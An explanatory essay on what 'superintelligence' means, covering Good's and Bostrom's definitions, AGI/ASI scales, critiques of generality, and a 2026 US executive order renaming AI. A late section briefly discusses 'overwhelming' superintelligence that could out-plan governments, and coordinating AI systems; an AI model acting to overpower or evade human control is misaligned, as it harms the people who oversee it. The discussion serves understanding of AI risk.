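# What superintelligence means, and whether machines that analyse data at scale would qualify

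## The word superintelligence and the ideas behind it

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. Machines already beat people at arithmetic, chess and many other single tasks, but the word usually applies only to a mind that would also outdo people at science, business, strategy, conversation and nearly everything else that takes thought. Researchers mostly use the word for artificial intelligence, which they then often call artificial superintelligence (ASI).

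The word has looser uses too. Some writers apply it to a system that excels in one field, others to a large group of cooperating programs, and since September 2026 US federal agencies have used it, under an executive order, for all AI. So whether a machine counts as superintelligent depends a good deal on who is using the word. Machines that draw conclusions from enormous amounts of data are hard to classify, because such a machine may hold more information than any person on almost any subject and yet do only one kind of work.

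### Good's machine and Bostrom's definitions

The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, traces the idea of superintelligence to Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, and to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion", a rapid growth in capability as AI improves AI. Good added that people would not need to invent anything more after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided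 it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

To start the intelligence explosion, a machine would only need to surpass people at designing machines, which is less than the definition requires. Without that ability, it could not start the explosion even if it surpassed people at everything else.

Good also thought the step from human-level intelligence to far beyond it would be short. In an earlier version of the argument, in *The Scientist Speculates* (1962), he supposed that anyone who could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard could build one with that of a baby at many times the expense. He supposed that a small percentage more would then be enough to build "the baby Newton". By 1965, B. V. Bowden had objected that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when people can make human brains "by the usual method". Good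 replied that an ultraintelligent machine would probably cost only twice as much, but he gave no evidence for this estimate or the earlier one.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did most to fix the meaning of the word. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a paper that put its arrival in the first third of the twenty-first century, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. He left open whether such an intellect would be conscious and what it would be made of, which could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. A *FAQ* he posted the same year adds a human brain with extra circuitry. He ruled out companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not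 intellects and are worse than one person at many things. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has the wording that most people now quote. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025), a chapter on using AI to augment human minds, repeats its tentative definition of a superintelligence as a mind of any kind whose abilities go far beyond "the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This compares a superintelligence with humans in general, whereas his earlier wording compared it with the best human brains. Another passage in the book, quoted by Wilks, returns to the best minds but narrows the range to "many very general cognitive domains". Bostrom conceded that this second definition was vague. The difference in range matters for a machine that analyses data, because it could plausibly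 cover many general domains long before it covered virtually all of them.

### Faster, more numerous, or better

Bostrom's book divides superintelligence into three forms, which he calls speed, collective and quality superintelligence.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, someone looking up a fact on the internet would have the answer ten times sooner if they ran at ten times normal speed.

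A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance, across many general domains, far exceeds that of anything that exists now. No member needs to be superhuman. A large bakery is a rough analogy, though on a far smaller scale. A hundred ordinary bakers can fill orders that none of them could fill alone, because the work divides into separate cakes. Ten people searching the internet for the same fact gain far less, because they mostly repeat one another's search.

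A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, so it can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. Faced with that work, we are something like a dog in front of a railway timetable. The dog could not understand the timetable even with more time or the help of other dogs.

Bostrom held that a superintelligence of any one form could in time develop the technology to create the others. Wilks finds this odd, because very fast calculators have existed for decades and no one considers them intelligent. He adds that AI improved through better theories, better algorithms and greater capacity, and that faster processors alone did not improve it. The calculator comparison fails because a speed superintelligence must already be able to do everything a human mind does. The rest of the objection is harder to dismiss. In Bostrom's account, a fast mind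 would improve its quality through research, because it could do centuries of science in a short time and science produces better algorithms. The three definitions leave open how much a researcher could achieve with more thinking time but no new experiments.

### Narrow systems, AGI and superintelligence

Bostrom used a separate term, domain-specific superintelligence, for machines that vastly surpass people in one field and are no use outside it. Erler and Müller give as examples Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, Google's program for Go, chess and shogi. They describe Deep Blue as the narrower of the two. "Narrow superhuman system" is a plainer name for the same thing, and probably a safer one, because readers won't take it to mean that a chess program is an early stage of superintelligence.

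Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets it at roughly the level of the median human, and reserves artificial superintelligence, or ASI, for systems with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. That definition excludes both AlphaGo (AlphaZero's predecessor) and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects rival definitions of AGI, including the one from OpenAI's mission statement: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that met this definition would already be well above the median person.

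Real AI systems improve unevenly, so it is misleading to treat narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence as three successive stages. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* presents this sequence in order to criticise it. *From AGI to ASI* accepts that current models are superhuman in many respects but not general enough to be AGI, so the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks when it arrives.

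Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, would abandon generality as a goal. They doubt that people are truly general, and want AI to specialise and be superhuman in its specialities. They propose aiming for an intelligence that can learn to outperform people at anything important that people do, and can also fill gaps in what people can do. But a system that could learn any important speciality on demand would be hard to tell from a superintelligence by its results, so the disagreement seems to be more about the method and the name than the outcome.

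### What a data-analysing system delivers

A data-analysing system takes in large amounts of data or text and returns predictions, explanations or findings. Some systems are statistical models. Training adjusts their internal numbers until their outputs fit past cases, and the models then apply those numbers to new cases. Other systems use a language model, which reads passages and writes an answer, often after running searches or small programs over the data. These systems may retrieve information, make predictions or produce insights, and people who call them superintelligent do not always make clear which of these abilities they mean.

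Suppose a hospital has twenty years of patient records. A doctor asks which patients took a certain drug and later had kidney trouble, and the system finds them. This is retrieval, because the answer was already in the records. The doctor then asks how likely her current patient is to return within a month. This is prediction, because the system has to estimate the answer from what happened to similar patients. Later, the system reports that the drug harms the kidneys only in people who also take a common antacid. Nobody had suspected this, a follow-up study confirms it, and the hospital changes its prescriptions. This is an insight, meaning a true conclusion that the data support, that was not obvious beforehand, and that changes what an informed person believes or does.

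Each part of that definition excludes some conclusions. Many surprising conclusions are false, because a large set of records contains thousands of patterns that arise by chance. Many true ones are already in textbooks, and some that are both true and new make no difference to anyone.

Good prediction does not guarantee insight either. A model may forecast readmissions very accurately without showing the doctor why they happen, and a real discovery about the antacid may barely improve the forecast for any one patient. Anyone can compare a retrieved record with the original, or check a prediction once the month is up. Confirming an insight takes a new study and someone who knows the field well enough to tell whether the finding is new. Superhuman retrieval is therefore easier to demonstrate than superhuman insight, so claims of superhuman insight call for caution when the evidence is really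 of retrieval.

Good estimated in 1965 that a person cannot learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and machines of his day could already store that many. He was impressed instead by human recall, the ability to find the right item at the right moment, and thought that simulating it would be a big step towards ultraintelligence. His plan included a large information-retrieval installation only as an accessory, which the machine might as well have because it would add little to the cost. He treated recall as a special case of statistical retrieval, where he saw one of the main difficulties as estimating the probabilities of events that have never occurred, which cannot be found by looking things up.

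A later dispute concerns the same point. Wilks reports that Bostrom imagined extending Watson, the IBM system that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, to hold, say, the Library of Congress, so that it would know far more than any human, think vastly faster, and be at least weakly superintelligent. Wilks disagreed. He argued that Watson won largely because it could press the button sooner than its human opponents, and that it applied shallow 1990s techniques to a fixed set of documents, with no representation of what the texts meant, not even a numerical one. His point about representation has dated, since language models do build numerical representations of text and can answer questions about it that no search for matching phrases could. But it is still true that adding books to a system increases what it can retrieve, and that whether it can also work out more depends on what it does with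 them.

### Four questions for any claim

The definitions differ mainly in whom the system must outperform, on how many tasks, and by what margin, and in whether it must act in the world or need only answer questions.

A definition of superintelligence needs to specify whom the machine must outperform. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human" is not a well-defined comparator, because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools that "human-level" amounts to a sociological comparison. That goes too far for practical purposes, since one can always name the comparator, but it is a good reason to insist on naming it. Beating a typical person is much easier than beating the best expert. An expert with a library and a computer is harder to beat than one without, and a large organisation is harder still. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, on the website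 of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the bar near the top, defining superintelligence as AI with which neither individuals nor real-world groups can compete in any practically important domain.

Counting tasks is hard because there is no agreed list of them. A chess engine does one thing. A system that reads research papers might work well in medicine, geology and law, which would make it very broad by subject but narrow by type of work (reading, comparing, concluding). Bostrom's 1998 definition also includes social skills.

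*Superintelligent* (Yudkowsky, 2016) offers a usable scale for comparing performance with that of humans in a single domain. Its grades are subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman (better than all people most of the time), strongly superhuman (better than all people by a significant margin) and optimal (impossible to improve on). The scale includes "optimal" because even a perfect player cannot beat a competent human at games like noughts and crosses. Yudkowsky defines a superintelligence as strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every cognitive domain. The philosopher David Chalmers set a wider gap in a definition reprinted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, which requires a superintelligence to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. That standard would be difficult to apply to an actual machine.

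Neither Good's definition nor Bostrom's requires a system to act. OpenAI's definition of AGI does, because it refers to "highly autonomous systems". An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and a system can be very capable without being one. Erler and Müller discuss a proposal for a moral adviser, better informed than any human expert, that would work out what a person's own values imply and leave the decision to that person. They observe that this adviser would be superhuman at moral reasoning without having to be an AGI.

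A pocket calculator beats the best human arithmetician, and even a large office of clerks, by an enormous margin, but it does only arithmetic and it only gives answers. *Why are we giving up on plain "superintelligence" so quickly?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the calculator and Deep Blue to object to people who now call a system superintelligent for beating most humans at some specific tasks. By that standard, superintelligence would have existed for as long as calculators have.

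A chess engine goes a little further, since it pursues a goal and picks its own moves. That makes it an agent of sorts inside the game, but it cannot do anything else. Even in chess, a win alone doesn't show how the engine won. Good pointed out that a program might sometimes beat a grandmaster just by using an opening trap stored on tape, which he called a hollow victory. He proposed shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game. With 1,440 possible starting positions, memorised openings would be of little use, and the program would have to work out its moves during the game.

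## Google DeepMind's 2026 standard of outperforming large groups of experts

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop after it reaches human level, gives one of the more demanding definitions of superintelligence. In it, Tim Genewein, Shane Legg and colleagues require an ASI to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks, while an AGI only has to match the median person.

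Google DeepMind's 2026 standard compares an ASI with a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of experts who work on a single problem for ten years, using only the technology and knowledge of 2010. The group is roughly the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. An ASI would reliably outperform it in perhaps a tenth of the time. A group of 20,000 would put in 200,000 person-years of skilled work, and the ASI would have about one year to do better.

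By this standard, a pocket calculator isn't superhuman even at arithmetic, because the experts it is compared with have computers. A chess engine would likewise have to beat the best engines of 2010, which already played better than any person. Modern engines can do that, but they would lose to the experts at every other task.

### Why the opponents are a group, and why they are stuck in 2010

The comparison is with a group because AIs are hard to count. One model can run as millions of copies in parallel, and it is unclear whether those copies are one mind or many. Genewein and colleagues avoid the question by setting the bar at the best result any human arrangement could achieve, whether by one brilliant individual or by a group of the ideal size. This also accounts for Bostrom's point that nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community. The machine would have to beat the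 best human talker at conversation and something like an aircraft company at designing an airliner.

Fixing the technology at 2010 keeps the standard from rising as better tools and textbooks make people more capable. Without a fixed date, people could, in the extreme case, match an ASI at any task by first inventing an ASI and then giving it the task, so no machine could ever pass. The experts could not build an ASI with 2010 technology within their ten years. Another year before modern AI would probably have worked as well.

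A drawback of the fixed date is that a system could beat the experts of 2010 and still lose to those of 2026, who have language models and other tools that nobody had in 2010. This becomes more likely every year.

Genewein and colleagues considered a definition that avoids this weakness, "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI if adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to how well it performs. They rejected it partly because it sets a higher standard, perhaps much higher, since people might still contribute something to systems already far beyond any human group. They also thought it would encourage the common mistake of thinking that people would have no role left. Even if people could add nothing to the system's thinking, someone would still have to direct it towards results that people find worthwhile. This second objection is more to the name than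 to the test, but the first is a fair reason to prefer the 2010 comparison.

AlphaGo and AlphaFold are too narrow to meet this standard, even though AlphaFold might well beat 20,000 biologists at its one task. The formal measure of intelligence behind the definition averages performance over all computable tasks, so excellence at one task hardly changes the result. Genewein and colleagues think a system that matched human experts across a broad range of tasks without exceeding them would arguably be a form of superintelligence, though it would fall short of their ASI.

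### What the standard asks of a data-analysing system

The amount a data-analysing system has read is often used to argue that it is superintelligent, but this argument is much weaker when the comparison is with a large group of experts. If each of the 20,000 experts reads five papers every working day, in ten years they will have read 250 million papers, counting repeats, which probably includes everything relevant to their problem. No single expert will have read them all, however, so the group may miss that a result in one paper explains a puzzle in another. To outperform the group, a data-analysing system would have to gain enough from reading everything itself to outweigh everything else the experts can do, including running experiments.

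Language models may also be limited by what Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. They learn from text, which contains concepts that people have already formed through long contact with the world, and they may be unable to form new concepts from raw data. If so, the speed at which AI has mastered tests written by people is a poor guide to how quickly it will go beyond what people know. This is a conjecture, and it would apply most to systems that learn only from what people have written.

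Even a system that could form new concepts would have to test them in the real world, and greater intelligence does not make a chemical reaction or a five-year clinical trial run ten times faster. No system could meet the tenfold speed requirement on problems that depend on such tests, so the requirement is best read as a rough guide.

AI may already be close to the standard on some tasks. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-built proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down under an outside force. Mathematicians had failed to settle that question for decades, but tens of thousands of them had never worked on it at once. Genewein and colleagues also mention an AI translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. The experts of 2010 could surely have translated a program of that size, so the AI's advantage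 there is mostly speed. Both results are weak evidence that AI could meet the standard on virtually all tasks.

### Levels of performance and breadth

Google DeepMind had set a lower standard three years earlier. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper on "levels of AGI", rates systems by performance (how well a system does compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks on which it performs at that level). The examples in the table come from that 2023 paper.

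| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people doing online piecework |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator Dall-E 2 | none yet |
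| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every person | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | none yet (this would be ASI) |

An ASI on this scale has to beat every individual at a wide range of tasks, but it does not have to beat a group. Watson, which Bostrom imagined extending into a weak superintelligence, is only competent and narrow on the same scale.

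Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who already have the relevant skill, so their percentiles are stricter than they look. To be competent at organic chemistry, a system must match the median chemist, whereas the median member of the public knows almost no organic chemistry. *From AGI to ASI* treats its median-human AGI as equivalent to Morris's "Competent AGI", but for any skill that most people lack, "Competent AGI" requires much more ability.

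Morris and colleagues did not supply a list of tasks, and they declined to specify what share of them a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but probably below 100%, since individual people are also better at some tasks than others. Their table has only two levels of breadth, so a system that is good at half of all cognitive tasks has no obvious place in it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) offers graded levels of generality instead.

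Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from capability, on a scale from a tool under full human control to an independent agent, so a system would not have to act on its own to be an ASI. They also suggest that an ASI might have abilities that no person has, such as an "oracular" ability to make high-quality predictions from large volumes of data. But a machine with only that ability would be a superhuman narrow system, like AlphaFold.

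*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a newer Google DeepMind proposal, replaces the single level with separate scores for ten cognitive faculties, such as perception, attention, reasoning and social cognition. An AI system and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks, and the system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of people it beats. This is a sensible way to describe a system around human level, but it is less informative about systems well above that level. A score at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties shows only that the system beats almost everyone in the sample, which is unlikely to include the world's best physicist.

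Burnell and colleagues also point out that tools can change what a test measures. If a system answers history questions by searching the internet, the test measures how well it searches and shows little about its memory. They recommend giving the people in the sample the same tools as the machine. Whether people get those tools could decide the result for a data-analysing system, which may get much of its power from search and statistical software.

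### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single score for AGI, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The score covers ten abilities, each worth 10%, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI. The abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of research on how people's results on different mental tests vary together. The paper scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

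| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed on simple tasks | 3% | 3% |
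| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, which means that neither could reliably learn something new and remember it later, as a person remembers a story or a colleague's preferences. The retrieval scores depend partly on whether a model makes facts up. GPT-5 is well behind current models, so its score is weak evidence of what AI can do at the end of 2026.

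A perfect score would still fall far short of Google DeepMind's standard for ASI. The comparison is with one educated adult, and Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not measuring the combined knowledge and skill of all such adults. GPT-5 already has the full 10% for mathematics, which covers subjects from arithmetic to calculus, so a system that settled a famous open problem would score no higher in that category. The tests also measure only the abilities that work depends on, not the work itself. A system with a perfect score would have what an educated adult needs to start training as a biologist. To meet the ASI standard, it would have to achieve more than a whole field of biologists could in ten years, and it would fail unless many copies of it, working together, were far more capable than one.

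No existing test measures performance from 100% up to that level. Genewein and colleagues regard building a finite, practical benchmark for general intelligence beyond the human range as an unsolved problem. Machines might generate increasingly hard tests, or evaluators might judge systems by their progress on open-ended goals such as scientific discovery, though those results come slowly. The comparison with the experts of 2010 is a thought experiment, since isolating 20,000 scientists from modern technology for a decade is impractical. The closest real evidence is probably a system's record on problems that large fields had failed to solve for years, but those problems are a small and unrepresentative sample of human tasks.

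The same machine can also count as AGI on one scale and not on another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) checks the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It compares the claim with five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the definitions based on task performance supported it. Those based on levels, on psychological tests or on how efficiently a system learns new skills did not, and the economic definitions needed unavailable evidence about replacing workers. One person chose and scored the definitions, so the exercise is an illustration more than a measurement. It does show why a claim that AGI or ASI has arrived means little until the speaker names the scale.

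### Can one scale fit an uneven machine?

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that no scale of this kind can work. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. There are many possible goals and environments, and no principled way to decide how much each should count. Someone could choose weights and calculate a single score, but other equally reasonable weights could give a very different score.

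GPT-5's AGI score, for example, depends on which abilities are counted. Counting only general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, it would have 29 points out of 30, or 97%. Counting only working memory, long-term storage, retrieval and speed, it would have 11 out of 40, or about 28%. Someone who wanted a machine to analyse documents might reasonably care most about knowledge, reading and mathematics, and conclude that GPT-5 was close to AGI.

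Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human-like patterns of ability "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to be "strange intelligence". A strange intelligence may be far better than people at some things and far worse at others, and may make surprising mistakes even in its best subjects. An image classifier that is right about thousands of pictures may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not think such a mistake shows that a system lacks general intelligence, any more than optical illusions show that people lack it. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine has the other abilities that tend to go with a high score in people.

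Some evidence points the other way. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected published results for 39 language models on 14 benchmarks. For the 19 models with complete results on five of the tests, a single underlying factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with the 40–60% typical of tests on people, so a model that did well on one test nearly always did well on the rest. On a set of four tests, the factor's share of the variation fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, when models that reason step by step began to appear.

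That drop is uncertain because the later group contains just four models. The high figures also need caution because, as Krakauer points out, newer models tend to be better than older ones at everything, which alone makes their scores rise together. Even a perfect correlation would only show that the models rank in the same order on every test. It would not reveal a serious weakness that they all share, such as the inability of GPT-4 and GPT-5 to store new memories.

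The philosophers' objection is a bigger problem for AGI than for ASI. A system that is excellent at some tasks and poor at others might count as human-level under one set of weights and not under another. But a system that beat large groups of experts at every task would rank above them under any weights. Google DeepMind's standard requires nearly that, so it has little need for a single scale. Because the standard includes the word "virtually", someone still has to decide which failures don't matter. A system that was superb at everything except, for example, recognising when it is wrong would be a hard case.

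Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that an uneven machine is much more likely than one that outperforms people at virtually everything. They reason that AI and human minds are built so differently that people will probably keep some advantages. Genewein and colleagues agree that progress may be uneven, but think AI is unlikely to level off near human ability, at least if groups of AIs count. The difference in construction makes it likely that the gaps in AI's abilities will be in odd places, but it is weaker evidence that developers will be unable to close them.

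### Is generality the right goal?

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, make the more basic objection that people mistake human abilities for general ones because they cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but an ordinary computer beats him easily, so he is good at chess only by comparison with other people. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of any of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

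Both sides could be right about this with little effect on the ASI standard, because the standard concerns tasks that people care about, and whether to call those tasks "general" is a question of vocabulary.

Goldfeder and colleagues' argument about limited resources is stronger. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single learning method is best for every problem, and they expect a machine that must both predict protein structures and fold laundry to be worse at proteins than a specialist. They therefore call the performance levels of Morris and colleagues unachievable. But the theorem covers all possible problems, including endless meaningless ones, whereas the problems people want solved have a lot of structure in common. An ASI could also contain specialists, since Google DeepMind's definition allows it to be a large collection of cooperating instances. Goldfeder and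 colleagues accept that a broad system might match a specialist by passing each task to a specialised part of itself, and they recommend combining specialists where a job needs several.

The proposal to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead of AGI is most persuasive about measurement. A checklist of skills never ends, and comparisons with people become less useful once machines are well ahead. The proposed measure is how quickly a system learns a new skill, which still works when no person can do the task. The proposal doesn't settle how to decide which tasks outside the human range are useful enough to count, so it still needs a list, or at least a rule for making one. A data-analysing system would not qualify merely by learning new kinds of analysis quickly, because it would also have to be able to learn everything else that people do.

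### Smarter than any person, or smarter than humanity

An AI that is smarter than any person may still be much less capable than humanity as a whole. Some people who worry about losing control of AI therefore distinguish moderate superintelligence from "overwhelming" superintelligence. A moderate superintelligence might outperform every individual and still lose to governments and companies determined to stop it. An overwhelming one could out-plan all of them, so even a small mismatch between its goals and human interests could have extreme results.

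The distinction is hard to apply to real systems. Whether an AI can overwhelm humanity depends on both how intelligent it is and how well people have prepared. Many moderate systems might together form an overwhelming one, particularly if they coordinated, or they might build one if they had the resources.

Definitions put the threshold at different points along this range. Morris and colleagues require an ASI to outperform every individual, while Genewein and colleagues require it to outperform tens of thousands of experts. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) requires superintelligence to outperform "collective human expertise", which seems to mean everyone's.

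Google DeepMind's standard compares a machine with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem. Humanity has rarely, if ever, managed anything like that. So although tens of thousands is numerically far closer to one person than to eight billion, a machine that could beat this group at virtually everything, in a tenth of the time, might be closer to overwhelming than we would expect from the group's size.

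## The US executive order of 2026 and other official and commercial uses of the word

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". In US federal usage, a machine therefore does not have to outperform anyone to count as superintelligent.

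The order covers official letters, public statements, websites, reports, policy papers and other documents that are not statutes (full text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). Under the order, the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the older terms, "to the maximum extent permitted by law". Agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants. The law firm Arnold & Porter says in its guide, *What’s In A Name?* (2026), that the order imposes no duties on private companies and has no penalties.

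Trump's stated reason for the new name is that today's technology far exceeds what people imagined when they first used the term "artificial intelligence". According to the order, "Super Intelligence" better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The order uses the definition of artificial intelligence in an existing law, section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code, so for now the new term means the same thing as the old one. The order does not list any capabilities that a system must have.

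### A café's pricing program

The law defines artificial intelligence very broadly, as a machine-based system that can, for objectives that people set, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" (as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*).

Suppose a café owner writes a short program to help her set the price of a coffee. Her till records show that she sold 100 cups a day at $3, 80 at $4 and 60 at $5. The program draws a straight line through these points, which implies that she sells 20 fewer cups a day for each extra dollar she charges. A cup costs $1 to make. The program calculates that profit peaks at $4.50, where she should sell 70 cups and make $245 a day, compared with $240 at $4 or $5. It therefore recommends $4.50, which she could have worked out by hand.

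This program runs on a machine and pursues an objective that a person chose, profit. It predicts sales and recommends a price, which affects real customers. Under the law, AI systems also take in information to "perceive" an environment, turn it into a model by automated analysis, and use the model to formulate options. Here the till records are the information, the straight line is the model and $4.50 is the option. "Perceive" is the weakest fit, because a court might decide that reading a list of sales is not perceiving. But that objection would also rule out many larger systems commonly called AI, such as those that banks use to spot fraud in transaction records. The café's program therefore plausibly counts as artificial intelligence under federal law and as Super Intelligence in a federal report.

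The definition has no minimum standard of performance either. A program that recommended charging $40 for a coffee would also qualify.

Almost any system that analyses data would meet this definition, because most of them produce predictions and recommendations. A system that only looked up old records might not. Most machines that draw conclusions from enormous amounts of data are therefore already superintelligent in the federal sense, as are many that use very little data and draw bad conclusions from it.

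### The missing definition

The reasons given in the order concern frontier systems, the most capable models, but its definition also covers the café's program. In the order, Trump gave the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to send him proposed wording for a new federal definition of Super Intelligence that reflects the capabilities the order describes. The deadline was 28 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Brit Hume Slaps Down Trump's SI Mandate*. No proposal seems to have become public by early December, and it is unclear whether Kratsios delivered one. Arnold & Porter point out that the order leaves open whether the proposal will be made public.

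A new definition could matter much more than the new name. Only Congress can change the law. If it replaced the current definition with one that covered only frontier systems, laws that rely on the current one might stop applying to simpler software. Some of that software could do harm when it goes wrong, such as a program that screens job applicants. Congress could avoid this by keeping "artificial intelligence" as the broad term and defining Super Intelligence as one kind of it.

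### Agencies, and then companies

Most federal agencies have adopted the name, though unevenly. NASA's introductory page on AI, which dates from May 2024, is now titled *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024) and carries a notice that cites the order. The State Department extended the wording to emails, speeches and official titles but kept the older term in legal language and historical records (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found both names in use at several departments. For example, the Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, but half of the 12 projects listed under its Office of Science had "AI" in their names.

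California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. A company that deals with both governments may therefore need two names for the same software. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, warns of a similar mismatch with international standards and companies' own compliance rules.

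Trump has also pressured people outside the government. On 8 October he wrote that the White House considers anyone who uses the old term to be "the enemy". On 28 November he complained that Shannon Bream, a Fox News host, kept saying "artificial intelligence", and wrote that Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), "will soon be making that term mandatory". He did not say who would have to use it. The SEC regulates stock markets and what listed companies tell their investors, so it has no obvious authority over a news programme.

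The SEC had announced no such rule by the end of November, according to IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'*. But the agency does use the new name. On 3 December its chief accountant published a statement on the responsible use of "super intelligence" in financial reporting (Newsroom America, *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026).

The SEC could push companies towards the name without a formal rule, for example by issuing guidance or having staff ask them why their filings use a different word, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). A binding requirement would probably need formal rulemaking, with an analysis of costs and benefits, and companies could challenge it as compelled speech under the First Amendment. They would have a precedent from 2015, when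 an appeals court ruled that the SEC could not force companies to use particular wording, according to 72news.ru's *Трамп решил сделать термин «суперинтеллект» обязательным* (2026), a Russian summary of an article in *The Atlantic*.

A mandatory name also creates a practical problem. One of the SEC's main jobs is to stop companies from misleading investors. A retailer that had to describe its pricing software as super intelligence would be making a claim that the SEC might well have asked it to justify if the retailer had made it voluntarily a year earlier.

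### The case for the new name, and the objections

Trump objects mainly to the word "artificial", which he told the United Nations "makes intelligence fake". InfoCom's *Ο Τραμπ χαρακτηρίζει «εχθρούς» όσους επιμένουν στον όρο «τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»* (2026) reports that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, agreed, comparing it to artificial sweeteners and flavours. In the name of the field, "artificial" only means made by people, but it is reasonable to worry that some people hear it as "fake" and underestimate what the technology can do. The old name also doesn't indicate how capable the best systems have become.

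The order's argument that today's systems exceed what the founders envisioned is weaker. The term "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 proposal by John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon for a summer project at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. Today's systems do not obviously exceed that vision, although they are far more advanced than anything the four could have built.

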